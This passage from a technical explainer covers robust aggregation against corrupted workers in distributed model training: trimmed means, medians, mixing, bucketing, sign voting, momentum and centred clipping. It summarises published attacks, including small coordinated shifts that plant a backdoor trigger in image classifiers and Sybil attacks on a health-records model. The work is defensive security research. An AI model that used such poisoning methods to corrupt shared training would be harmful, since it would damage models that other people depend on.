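where x̄ is the average of the reports in S. The inequality must hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. The constant κ compares the squared error with the variance of the honest reports, and a smaller κ is better. The definition involves no probabilities and puts no limit on what the corrupted workers send.

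When honest workers have different means, the variance of their reports is about G² + σ²/n. More samples shrink σ²/n toward zero, but an error of up to √κ · G remains.

The smallest possible κ comes from the argument with ones and zeros that Chen and colleagues used for a server that guesses the number of corrupted workers. When the guess is right, their limit becomes

κ ≥ b/(m − 2b).

With three corrupted workers out of eleven, no rule can guarantee a squared error below 0.6 times the variance of the honest reports. If eight workers send 0 and three send 1, the three 1s may all come from corrupted workers. The honest reports then have zero variance, so a rule whose error is bounded by a multiple of the variance must return 0. But the corrupted workers may instead be among those sending 0, which leaves five honest 0s and three honest 1s, with an average of 0.375 and a variance of 0.234. Returning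 0 then gives a squared error of 0.141, which is 0.6 times the variance.

The same argument extends the opening example to rules that don't use signs. Any rule that guards against one corrupted worker among five must return 0 for the reports 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, because the four zeros might be the only honest reports.

Allouah and colleagues prove the following values, with "mixing" as described in the next section.

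| Rule | κ | 1% corrupted | 10% corrupted | 3 of 11 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | b/(m − 2b) | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 6b(m − b)/(m − 2b)² | 0.062 | 0.84 | 5.8 |
| Median or geometric median | 4(m − b)²/(m − 2b)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Median after mixing | 8b/(m − b) times (median's κ + 1) | 0.41 | 5.4 | 34 |

The trimmed mean's κ shrinks with the corrupted fraction, but the median's does not. This difference comes from the rules themselves, so a better proof would not remove it. Suppose 50 honest workers report −1, 50 report +1, and one corrupted worker copies a report of +1. The median is then +1, which is a full standard deviation of the honest reports away from their mean of 0. That error stays the same however many honest workers there are, as long as they split evenly. The trimmed mean drops one report from each end and averages the remaining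 49 reports of −1 and 50 of +1, which gives about 0.01.

The dimension d doesn't appear in the table because the definition sums the variance over all coordinates. The coordinate-wise median's error still grows with √d, so a small κ doesn't remove the dependence on dimension as a spectral filter is designed to do.

### Mixing and bucketing

Both usual fixes average reports before applying the robust rule, so that each input represents more of the population. Suppose 80 of 100 honest workers have the value 0 and 20 have the value 10. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. The server must tolerate up to five corrupted workers.

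Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, replaces each report by the average of the m − b reports closest to it, including itself. Here m − b is 95. A worker that sent 0 gets the average of all 80 zeros and 15 of the tens, which is 1.58. A worker that sent 10 gets the average of all 20 tens and 75 zeros, which is 2.11. The median of these new values is 1.58, much closer to 2 than the original median of 0.

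A false report can enter an honest worker's average only if it is at least as close to that worker's report as some honest report is, so an enormous value is excluded. At most b of the m − b reports in the average can be false. Allouah and colleagues use these two facts to show that mixing turns a rule with constant κ into one with a constant of at most 8b/(m − b) · (κ + 1). *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes a different mixing step that reduces the factor 8b/(m − b) to 4b/(m − b).

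Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proposed bucketing, a version of the median of group averages that allows any robust rule in place of the median. The server randomly assigns workers to buckets of s and applies the rule to the bucket averages. With buckets of five, about 32% of the buckets in the example contain no worker with the value 10 and about 42% contain exactly one, so the median of the 20 bucket averages is typically 2.

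Bucketing also has the same drawback, since a corrupted worker spoils its whole bucket. Five corrupted workers can spoil a quarter of the 20 buckets, and ten can spoil half, which lets them control the median. The server must therefore use smaller buckets when it expects more corruption. With the right size, bucketing reduces the geometric median's squared error to order α times the honest variance, which is the best possible order. In the test with 20 honest workers, buckets of two raised the coordinate-wise median's result from 80.4% to 95.6%.

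Allouah and colleagues object that this guarantee holds only on average over the random shuffles. Mixing is not random, but the server must compare every pair of reports, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 phones. To compare the two methods, the team trained digit classifiers with 17 workers, four of them corrupted, whose data differed strongly. The table gives each combination's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Without corrupted workers, the plain average reached 98.0%.

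| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing gave the best worst-case result for every rule, but it was not best in every comparison. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% without mixing and 81.3% with it.

The theorem does not explain these gains. With four of 17 workers corrupted, mixing worsens the median's guaranteed κ from 8.3 to 23. Mixing improves the median's guarantee only when fewer than about 9% of workers are corrupted, and it doesn't improve the trimmed mean's guarantee at any level of corruption. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, would show the benefit.

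### The floor in training

Training adds a complication, because the honest workers' disagreement can change as the model changes. Ruan and colleagues describe it with two constants. If g is the honest workers' average gradient at some model, their individual gradients vary around g by at most

G² + B²‖g‖².

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, while B measures disagreement that fades as the gradient shrinks. A model large enough to fit every worker's data at once may have G = 0, because every worker's gradient is zero at such a fit.

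A short calculation shows where training can get stuck. The server stops changing the model when its aggregation rule returns zero. The rule's error at that point is g itself, so by the definition of κ

‖g‖² ≤ κ(G² + B²‖g‖²), which gives ‖g‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²).

If G = 1 and κ = 0.6, the best possible value when three of eleven workers are corrupted, the squared gradient can remain as large as 0.6 for B = 0 and 1.5 for B = 1. The bound goes to infinity as B² approaches 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, where the guarantee disappears.

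Ruan and colleagues prove that training with noisy gradients has an error floor of this order, and they construct problems in which it occurs. An earlier result gave a floor of order b/(m − (2 + B²)b) · G² for every algorithm. The two formulas agree for a rule with the smallest possible κ, and the new one is larger for all other rules. The new bound is tight only in the sense that nobody can prove a better one from κ alone, because the construction uses an aggregation rule designed to err as much as κ permits. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may do better.

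Gradient noise adds a second term, of order κσ²/(1 − κB²), to the error floor. Workers can remove this term by sending a running average of their gradients, called momentum, for the same reason running averages help in the scalar algorithm. Momentum can't remove the term that comes from G.

If G = 0, the floor disappears as well. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then converges to a point with zero gradient despite the corrupted workers, as long as B² is small compared with 1/α. As the honest gradients come together near the end of training, false gradients must be closer to them to avoid standing out.

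### When the server knows how the workers differ

The floor exists because the server can't predict how an honest worker should differ from the others. In some problems it can. Suppose the unknown mean μ is a list of d numbers, and worker i measures the combination

aᵢ·μ = aᵢ₁μ₁ + aᵢ₂μ₂ + … + aᵢ_dμ_d

with weights aᵢ that the server knows. This is the general setting of Ganesh and colleagues, who developed the scalar algorithm as a special case of it. Two honest workers may now send very different numbers, but both are consistent with the same μ.

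The algorithm hardly changes. The server compares worker i's running average yᵢ with the value that its current estimate x predicts, and moves x along aᵢ in the direction that reduces the difference:

x ← x + γ aᵢ sign(yᵢ − aᵢ·x).

In the long run this minimises the sum of the absolute differences |yᵢ − aᵢ·x|.

If the estimate is off by a vector v, worker i's measurement is off by |aᵢ·v|. An honest worker pulls the estimate back with that strength, and a corrupted one can push it away with at most that strength. The method therefore needs the honest pulls to win whichever b workers are corrupted and whichever way the estimate is off. For every set C of b workers and every v other than zero, the condition is

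sum of |aᵢ·v| over the workers outside C > sum of |aᵢ·v| over the workers in C.

When all workers measure the same single number, every aᵢ is 1 and the condition becomes (m − b)|v| > b|v|, which requires a majority of workers to be honest.

When workers measure different quantities, an honest majority isn't enough. Suppose nine workers measure three quantities, with three workers assigned to each. If the estimate is wrong only in the first quantity, measurements from the six workers assigned to the others can't reveal the error, so at least two of the three workers measuring the first must be honest. The system therefore tolerates only one corrupted worker out of nine, because two could both be measuring the same quantity.

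The condition is also necessary for this method, even without noise. If it fails for some C and v, the workers in C can report what they would measure if the mean were μ + v. At the true μ, the absolute differences add up to the sum over C. At μ + v, the workers in C fit perfectly and the differences add up to the sum over everyone else, which is no larger, so μ + v fits at least as well as μ. In the system of nine, if the first quantity is 10 and two of its three workers report 50, the best fit for that quantity is 50.

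Well-chosen measurements can reduce the number of workers needed. With one corrupted worker, measuring two quantities separately takes six workers. Four are enough if they measure μ₁, μ₂, (μ₁ + μ₂)/√2 and (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2, because an error in any direction shows up in at least three measurements. Without the scaling by √2, an equal error in both quantities affects the sum as much as the other three measurements together, and the condition fails. Using these four workers also takes more time. Their slowdown factor K is about 5.8, compared with 2 for four workers that all measure the same number, one of them corrupted.

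### Seven paths through a network

Roy and colleagues compare the method with the usual aggregation rules in a simulated network. Seven workers each measure the total delay along one path, and the server uses these totals to estimate the delay of each link. There are eight links but only seven paths, so the totals can't determine every link's delay even if all workers are honest. Roy and colleagues therefore assume that the five links at the edge of the network have the same mean delay, as is common in such problems. This leaves four unknown means, with true values between 5.47 and 13.58, and the paths then satisfy the condition for one corrupted worker. If the edge links have different mean delays, the estimate will be wrong whatever the corrupted worker does.

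The competing methods include the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a spectral filter, each with and without buckets of three. These methods use each worker's report to get a gradient, which shows how to change the estimate to reduce that worker's squared error. The server then combines the seven gradients with the robust rule.

In this problem, all honest gradients are zero at the true μ, so G = 0 and the rival methods need not have an error floor. Away from μ, each honest gradient points along its own aᵢ, and these gradients can differ greatly. In the system of nine workers, each worker's gradient is zero except in the quantity it measures, so every coordinate has six zeros and at most three other values. The coordinate-wise median is then zero everywhere, and the estimate never leaves its starting point, even with all nine workers honest.

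In the simulation, the corrupted worker knows the other workers' gradients. It chooses its report so that its gradient is as close as possible to their average plus one standard deviation, which makes the report hard to recognise as false. The noise has a standard deviation of 100, at least seven times the delays. Roy and colleagues averaged the errors over ten runs and tried two step-size schedules for the competing methods.

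The sign-based method was competitive with the other methods when all workers reported in every round. It clearly outperformed them when workers reported one at a time and the other methods updated only after every group of workers had sent something. Its advantage was largest when Roy and colleagues multiplied all the weights aᵢ by ten to make the gradients differ more.

This experiment uses one small network with one corrupted worker, and Roy and colleagues present it as a controlled comparison rather than a full empirical study. The attack imitates one designed against rules that combine gradients. The hardest attack on the sign-based method would be a worker that always votes the wrong way. The evidence that the method tolerates such a worker is the convergence proof, which covers every strategy.

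### Recovering part of the answer

When the condition fails, the server may still recover some of the unknown quantities exactly. Roy and colleagues give an example with five workers and two quantities. Three workers measure μ₁, the fourth measures μ₁ − μ₂ and the fifth measures μ₁ + μ₂. If the estimate is wrong in μ₂ alone, only the fourth and fifth workers' measurements reveal the error. One of these workers may be corrupted and pull the estimate as strongly as the honest one, so the condition fails.

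Let μ₁ = 10 and μ₂ = 3. Honest workers would report 10, 10, 10, 7 and 13. Now suppose the fifth worker is corrupted and reports 113. The server minimises

3|x₁ − 10| + |x₁ − x₂ − 7| + |x₁ + x₂ − 113|.

With x₁ = 10, the sum is 100 for every x₂ between 3 and 103, so it gives the server almost no information about μ₂. But raising x₁ by 1 adds 3 to the first term and reduces the others by at most 2 in total, so the minimum stays at x₁ = 10 and the server recovers μ₁ exactly.

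The general theorem splits the possible errors into directions in which the server must estimate μ correctly and directions in which it may be wrong. The honest workers must still outweigh any b others, but only for errors with a nonzero component in the required directions. The minimum then gives the required part of μ exactly, and the corrupted workers can distort only the rest. Roy and colleagues prove this for noiseless reports and state that the same idea applies to noisy ones.

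## Does voting on signs protect the training of a model?

Every training step of a neural network is a new mean-estimation problem, because the true gradient changes whenever the model does. The server therefore can't keep averaging a worker's samples indefinitely, as it does in the scalar algorithm. It has to estimate each gradient from noisy values that the workers compute on small random batches of data.

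In the simplest sign-based method the server never receives those numbers. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, let the workers vote on the direction of every parameter:

1. Each worker computes its gradient and sends one bit per component, the sign.
2. For each component, the server adds up the signs and sends back the sign of the total.
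3. Every worker lowers the parameter by a fixed step if the majority sent +1, and raises it by the same step if the majority sent −1.

Voting on signs takes 32 times less communication than sending 32-bit numbers, in both directions. A corrupted worker has one vote per component, so an enormous gradient counts no more than a tiny one. If the number of workers m is odd, most signs are positive exactly when the median of the gradients is positive. The server therefore gets the sign of the coordinate-wise median, and corrupted workers can change the result of a vote only by moving that median across zero.

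### Attackers who guess and attackers who know

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the method converges whenever fewer than half of the workers are corrupted. Suppose training runs for T steps and each worker uses T fresh samples per step. Measure the size of a gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its components. Then the average size over the run is, in expectation, at most

(2/√T) · [ (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / ((1 − 2α)√m) + √((L₁ + … + L_d) · Δ) ].

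Here σⱼ is the noise of component j in a single sample, Lⱼ bounds how fast that component changes as the model's parameters change, and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The factor 1/(1 − 2α) also measured the slowdown of the scalar algorithm, but in this bound it multiplies only the noise term. When 40% of workers are corrupted, the factor is 5, which has the same effect on that term as dividing the number of workers by 25.

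The factor comes from counting votes. Suppose an honest worker sends the right sign of some component with probability p, which is a little above one half. The theorem covers "blind" attackers, who may multiply their own gradient by any numbers they like but must choose the numbers before seeing it. The worst they can do is multiply by −1, and each of them then sends the right sign with probability 1 − p. The expected share of right votes is

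(1 − α)p + α(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2α)(p − 1/2).

This is above one half for every α below one half, however close p is to one half. Blind attackers shrink the honest margin but can't reverse it, because their own gradients are noisy and they often vote for the right sign by mistake. This class of attackers is narrow and excludes even a broken worker that always sends +1, because that worker never votes for the right sign on a component whose true sign is −1.

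Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, studied attackers who know the true gradient, see the honest reports and collude. Since a vote has no size, their best strategy is for all of them to send the wrong sign. Only honest workers then cast right votes, and the right sign wins on average only if

(1 − α)p > 1/2, or equivalently α < 1 − 1/(2p).

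If 20 of 100 workers are corrupted and each worker's own gradient has the right sign with probability p = 0.6, the 80 honest workers cast about 48 right votes and 32 wrong ones. If the corrupted workers invert their own gradients, they add about 8 right votes and 12 wrong ones, and the right sign wins by 56 to 44. If they know the true sign and all vote against it, the right sign loses by 48 to 52.

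The table gives the largest corrupted fraction the vote tolerates. The second column assumes normal noise.

| Chance p that an honest sign is right | Size of the true gradient, in standard deviations of an honest report | Limit if attackers invert their own gradients | Limit if attackers know the true sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 50% | 33% |
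| 0.9 | 1.28 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 50% | 49% |

The last column is the median's maximum bias in another form. If a component has true value g > 0 and honest reports vary around it with standard deviation s, then p = Φ(g/s), and the condition becomes

(1 − α)Φ(g/s) > 1/2.

The maximum bias β satisfies the same condition with an equals sign. The vote therefore gives the correct sign when g is larger than βs, the farthest that corrupted workers can push the median.

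Successful training shrinks the gradient g. As g approaches zero, p approaches one half and the tolerance approaches zero. The convergence theorem of Mengoli and colleagues assumes that α stays below 1 − 1/(2p), but no positive α can satisfy this all the way to a minimum. They acknowledge that robustness becomes a problem when the gradient is small compared with the noise. For a fixed batch size, informed attackers can hold each component at about βs, and the errors over d components add up to β√d · s, as they do for the coordinate-wise median. Larger batches reduce s and therefore this error.

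Measurements by Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the weak-signal case is typical. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with batches of 128 images. From about the 40th pass through the data onward, every gradient component was smaller than 1.15 times the standard deviation of its noise. If the noise is normally distributed, informed attackers making up 43% of the workers could outvote the honest ones on even the clearest component.

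### When honest signs point the wrong way

This assumes that p is above one half, which can fail even without an attacker. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient component that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, so the parameter should go down, but 90% of the signs are negative, so the vote usually moves it up, and adding workers makes this error more likely.

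Larger batches help because each worker takes the sign of an average. An average of up to 50 such samples is positive if at least one of them is 50. The chance of this is 47% with six samples per worker, 52% with seven and about 90% with 22. Seven samples are therefore enough for the honest vote to go the right way, but informed attackers could then reverse it with only about 4% of the workers.

The problem is again the gap between the median and the mean of skewed data. Bernstein and colleagues rule out this gap by assuming that the noise has a single peak and is symmetric around the true gradient. They support the assumption with histograms for three randomly chosen weights at batch size 128, all close to symmetric. This is weak evidence for other models and smaller batches. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, tested an unfavourable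 case with 16 honest workers that each processed one image of a handwritten digit at a time. Each digit was half as common as the one before. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy, which is the share of those two digits in the data.

### What happened when researchers attacked

The early experiments used mild attacks. Yin and colleagues trained digit classifiers with corrupted workers that replaced every label y with 9 − y but otherwise computed their gradients as usual. The server took the median or trimmed mean of the full gradients, without reducing them to signs.

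| Model | Corrupted workers | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

When two of 40 datasets were mislabelled, the plain average lost 11 points, and the median recovered almost all of that loss. When one of ten workers was corrupted, the median recovered only about 10 of the 17 points lost.

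Bernstein and colleagues tested sign voting on a much larger task, using seven machines to train a 50-layer network on ImageNet. The corrupted machines sent the opposite of their own signs. The network still learned when three of the seven did this, although training was slightly unstable until the learning rate was lowered. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, sign voting degraded gradually as the number of attackers grew, whereas Multi-Krum, a rule that averages the reports closest to their neighbours, failed abruptly when there were more than two attackers, the number it was set to tolerate.

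Workers that invert their own signs are the theorem's blind attackers, and they do much less damage than attackers that know the true signs. If each honest worker has the right sign with probability p = 0.6, a vote among seven honest workers is right on 71% of components. If three of the seven invert their signs, that falls to 53%, so the model still drifts slightly in the right direction. Three attackers that knew the true signs would lower it to 13%, because all four honest workers would have to be right.

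Mengoli and colleagues tested something closer to the informed attacker in 2025. They trained a digit classifier with 27 workers. The attackers pooled their gradients, took a majority vote among themselves to estimate the true sign, and all sent the opposite. The outcome depended on the batch size:

| Images per worker and step | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | No convergence with more than 33% attackers |
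| 256 | 200 | No convergence with 48% attackers |
| 512 | 200 | Convergence with up to 48% attackers |

The pattern fits the tolerance condition, since larger batches make honest signs more reliable. The easy task probably helped training succeed at 48%. When the 13 attackers guess a sign correctly, a single mistake among the 14 honest workers is enough to make the vote wrong, and even at p = 0.9 all 14 are right only 23% of the time. Training could therefore succeed only through components on which the honest workers almost never erred. Each result also comes from a single run.

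### Voting on models instead of gradients

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, use signs in another place. Every worker keeps its own copy of the model, xᵢ, and sends the copy instead of a gradient. The server keeps a copy x₀. With gᵢ for worker i's gradient and γ for the step size, the updates for each parameter are

xᵢ ← xᵢ − γ[gᵢ + λ sign(xᵢ − x₀)],

x₀ ← x₀ − γ[r(x₀) + λ(sign(x₀ − x₁) + … + sign(x₀ − xₘ))],

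where r is the gradient of a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Each honest worker learns from its own data while a pull of fixed strength λ draws it towards the server, and the server moves towards the side on which most copies lie. A corrupted worker can contribute at most γλ to the server's move in any parameter, whether it sends 10 or 10 million. Only the number of corrupted workers affects an update. This is the scalar algorithm of Ganesh and colleagues with models in place of running averages.

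When honest workers hold different data, a worker's own gradient is usually not zero at the model that is best for all of them together. The pull can keep the worker at that model only if λ is at least as large as every component of that gradient, so more varied data requires a larger λ. But a larger λ also gives attackers more power, because the guaranteed squared error contains a term of order λ²b² that never goes away. Doubling the number of corrupted workers makes this term four times as large. The proof also requires losses that curve upwards in every direction and have a single minimum, so it does not cover neural networks.

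Li and colleagues tested RSA on handwritten digits with a simple regression model and 20 workers, of which four or eight were corrupted. When the corrupted workers sent constant, random, or enlarged sign-flipped reports, RSA performed about as well as the geometric median and took far less computing time. Its advantage was clearest when each pair of workers held a single digit and the corrupted workers all copied one honest worker. With eight corrupted workers, the honest workers' data lacked four digits, so no method could exceed about 60% accuracy. RSA came close to that, while the median and the geometric median failed. But the team tuned λ and the step size separately for different attacks, with λ ranging from 0.01 to 0.5, and a real server wouldn't know which attack to expect.

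### Shifts too small to notice

A robust rule can easily counter enormous or inverted reports. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers do better by staying within the honest noise. In every round, all corrupted workers report something close to the honest mean, shifted by about one standard deviation in every component. No single report looks unusual. The honest errors point in random directions and cancel over time, but the shifts add up. The attackers don't need to see the honest workers' reports, because they can estimate the honest mean and spread from their own workers' data.

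The team trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 20% of the workers corrupted and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the classifier's accuracy was 59.6%. The table shows the share of that accuracy lost under each rule. Krum keeps the report closest to its neighbours, and Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed mean.

| Rule | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
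| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The plain average did best. It moves by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 standard deviations, because the honest 80% dilute the shift. A median over many workers would move by 0.32, because the false reports all lie on the same side of it and it ignores how far away they are. Krum does worst because the false reports resemble one another, which makes each of them look well supported. Baruch and colleagues also found that a small shift can hurt training. When they shifted every worker by half a standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%.

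Smaller shifts can be more dangerous because they go unnoticed. With 24% of the workers corrupted and shifts limited to 0.2 standard deviations, the attackers planted a backdoor that made the model give an answer of their choice when an image contained a small pattern of pixels. Under each of the three robust rules, the model gave that answer for more than 80% of the images with the pattern. Its accuracy on normal images was still between 51.9% and 55.6%.

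These tests did not include sign voting, but it has the same weakness. It treats each round separately, and the strongest attackers against it push every component the same way in every round.

The effect of such an attack can be calculated for a model with one parameter x and loss cx²/2, whose gradient is cx. If the attackers can bias each gradient estimate by δ, training stops where the bias cancels the gradient, at x = δ/c, with an excess loss of δ²/(2c). If the server knows only that the noise has variance at most σ², the attackers can make δ of order σ√α. The excess loss is then of order ασ²/c, however long training lasts, and it is larger when the loss is flatter (smaller c).

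Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method can avoid an error of this order if its output stays the same when the workers' names are shuffled in each round. Such methods include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and a majority vote on fresh gradients. By the two-curve argument, the reports from a single round can fit two different true gradients equally well. If the method ignores names, more rounds only add draws from the same ambiguous mixture, so they can't show which gradient is the true one. A server that tracks workers by name could notice that one of them errs in the same direction round after round.

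### Letting workers average over time

The defence that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients,

vᵢ ← θvᵢ + (1 − θ)gᵢ,

and sends vᵢ instead of gᵢ. If the gradient hardly changes over the averaging period, this reduces the noise variance by the factor (1 − θ)/(1 + θ). With θ = 0.9 the standard deviation falls to about a quarter, and with θ = 0.99 to about a fourteenth. A constant false shift does not shrink, so attackers who want to stay hidden have to make it smaller too.

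The same calculation applies to sign voting. Take a component whose true gradient is only 0.1 standard deviations of its noise.

| Momentum θ | Chance that an honest sign is right | Limit on α if attackers know the true sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 46% |

These are best cases because the model moves while the average builds up. With θ = 0.99, the average mixes in gradients from roughly a hundred earlier models. The server therefore has to take smaller steps when it uses more momentum. Bernstein and colleagues already had their workers send the sign of a momentum term in their main experiments, although their theorem leaves out momentum.

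For a rule whose squared error is at most a constant times α times the honest variance, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum removes the floor. After T steps the average squared gradient is of order

σ · √((1/m + α)/T),

which goes to zero. With 100 workers, ten corrupted ones raise 1/m + α from 0.01 to 0.11, so training needs about 11 times as many steps for the same guarantee. Adding more workers at the same α barely reduces this cost. The proof assumes that honest workers draw from the same data. If they don't, the part of the floor that comes from their differences remains, as Ruan and colleagues showed.

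The coordinate-wise median doesn't meet the condition on the squared error, so Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with their own rule, centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result, clips each worker's difference from it to a maximum length τ, and adds the average of the clipped differences. One worker can then move the result by at most τ/m, much as in Huber's estimator. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, between five and eleven of them corrupted, all the robust rules lost considerable accuracy under the small-shift attack when they used no momentum. Momentum helped nearly all of them, including the coordinate-wise median, and centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

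*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigns the small-shift attacks to get past centred clipping. The new attacks work because the server sends its reference point to every worker, so the attackers know exactly what it will measure their reports against. They don't contradict the theorem for centred clipping, because with 10% corrupted workers its proof allows an error of 20 times the typical distance between two honest reports.

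Any defence that relies on memory also needs workers to keep their identities. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if an attacker can corrupt different workers in each round, their negative result applies to every method, including those that use momentum. An attacker can also get around memory by joining under many names (a Sybil attack), and the researchers suggest registering participants in advance.

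*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested such attacks on a model trained on patient data. It scored the model by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. With plain averaging, the AUC fell to 0.83 when 17% of the participants were Sybils and to 0.57 at 33%. Three robust rules, including the median and Krum, withstood even attackers that adapted to them, as long as the Sybils were a minority. All three failed at 50% and 60% Sybils. A defence that compared the participants' past updates kept the AUC at 0.89 even at 60%, because the Sybils in that test all sent identical updates.
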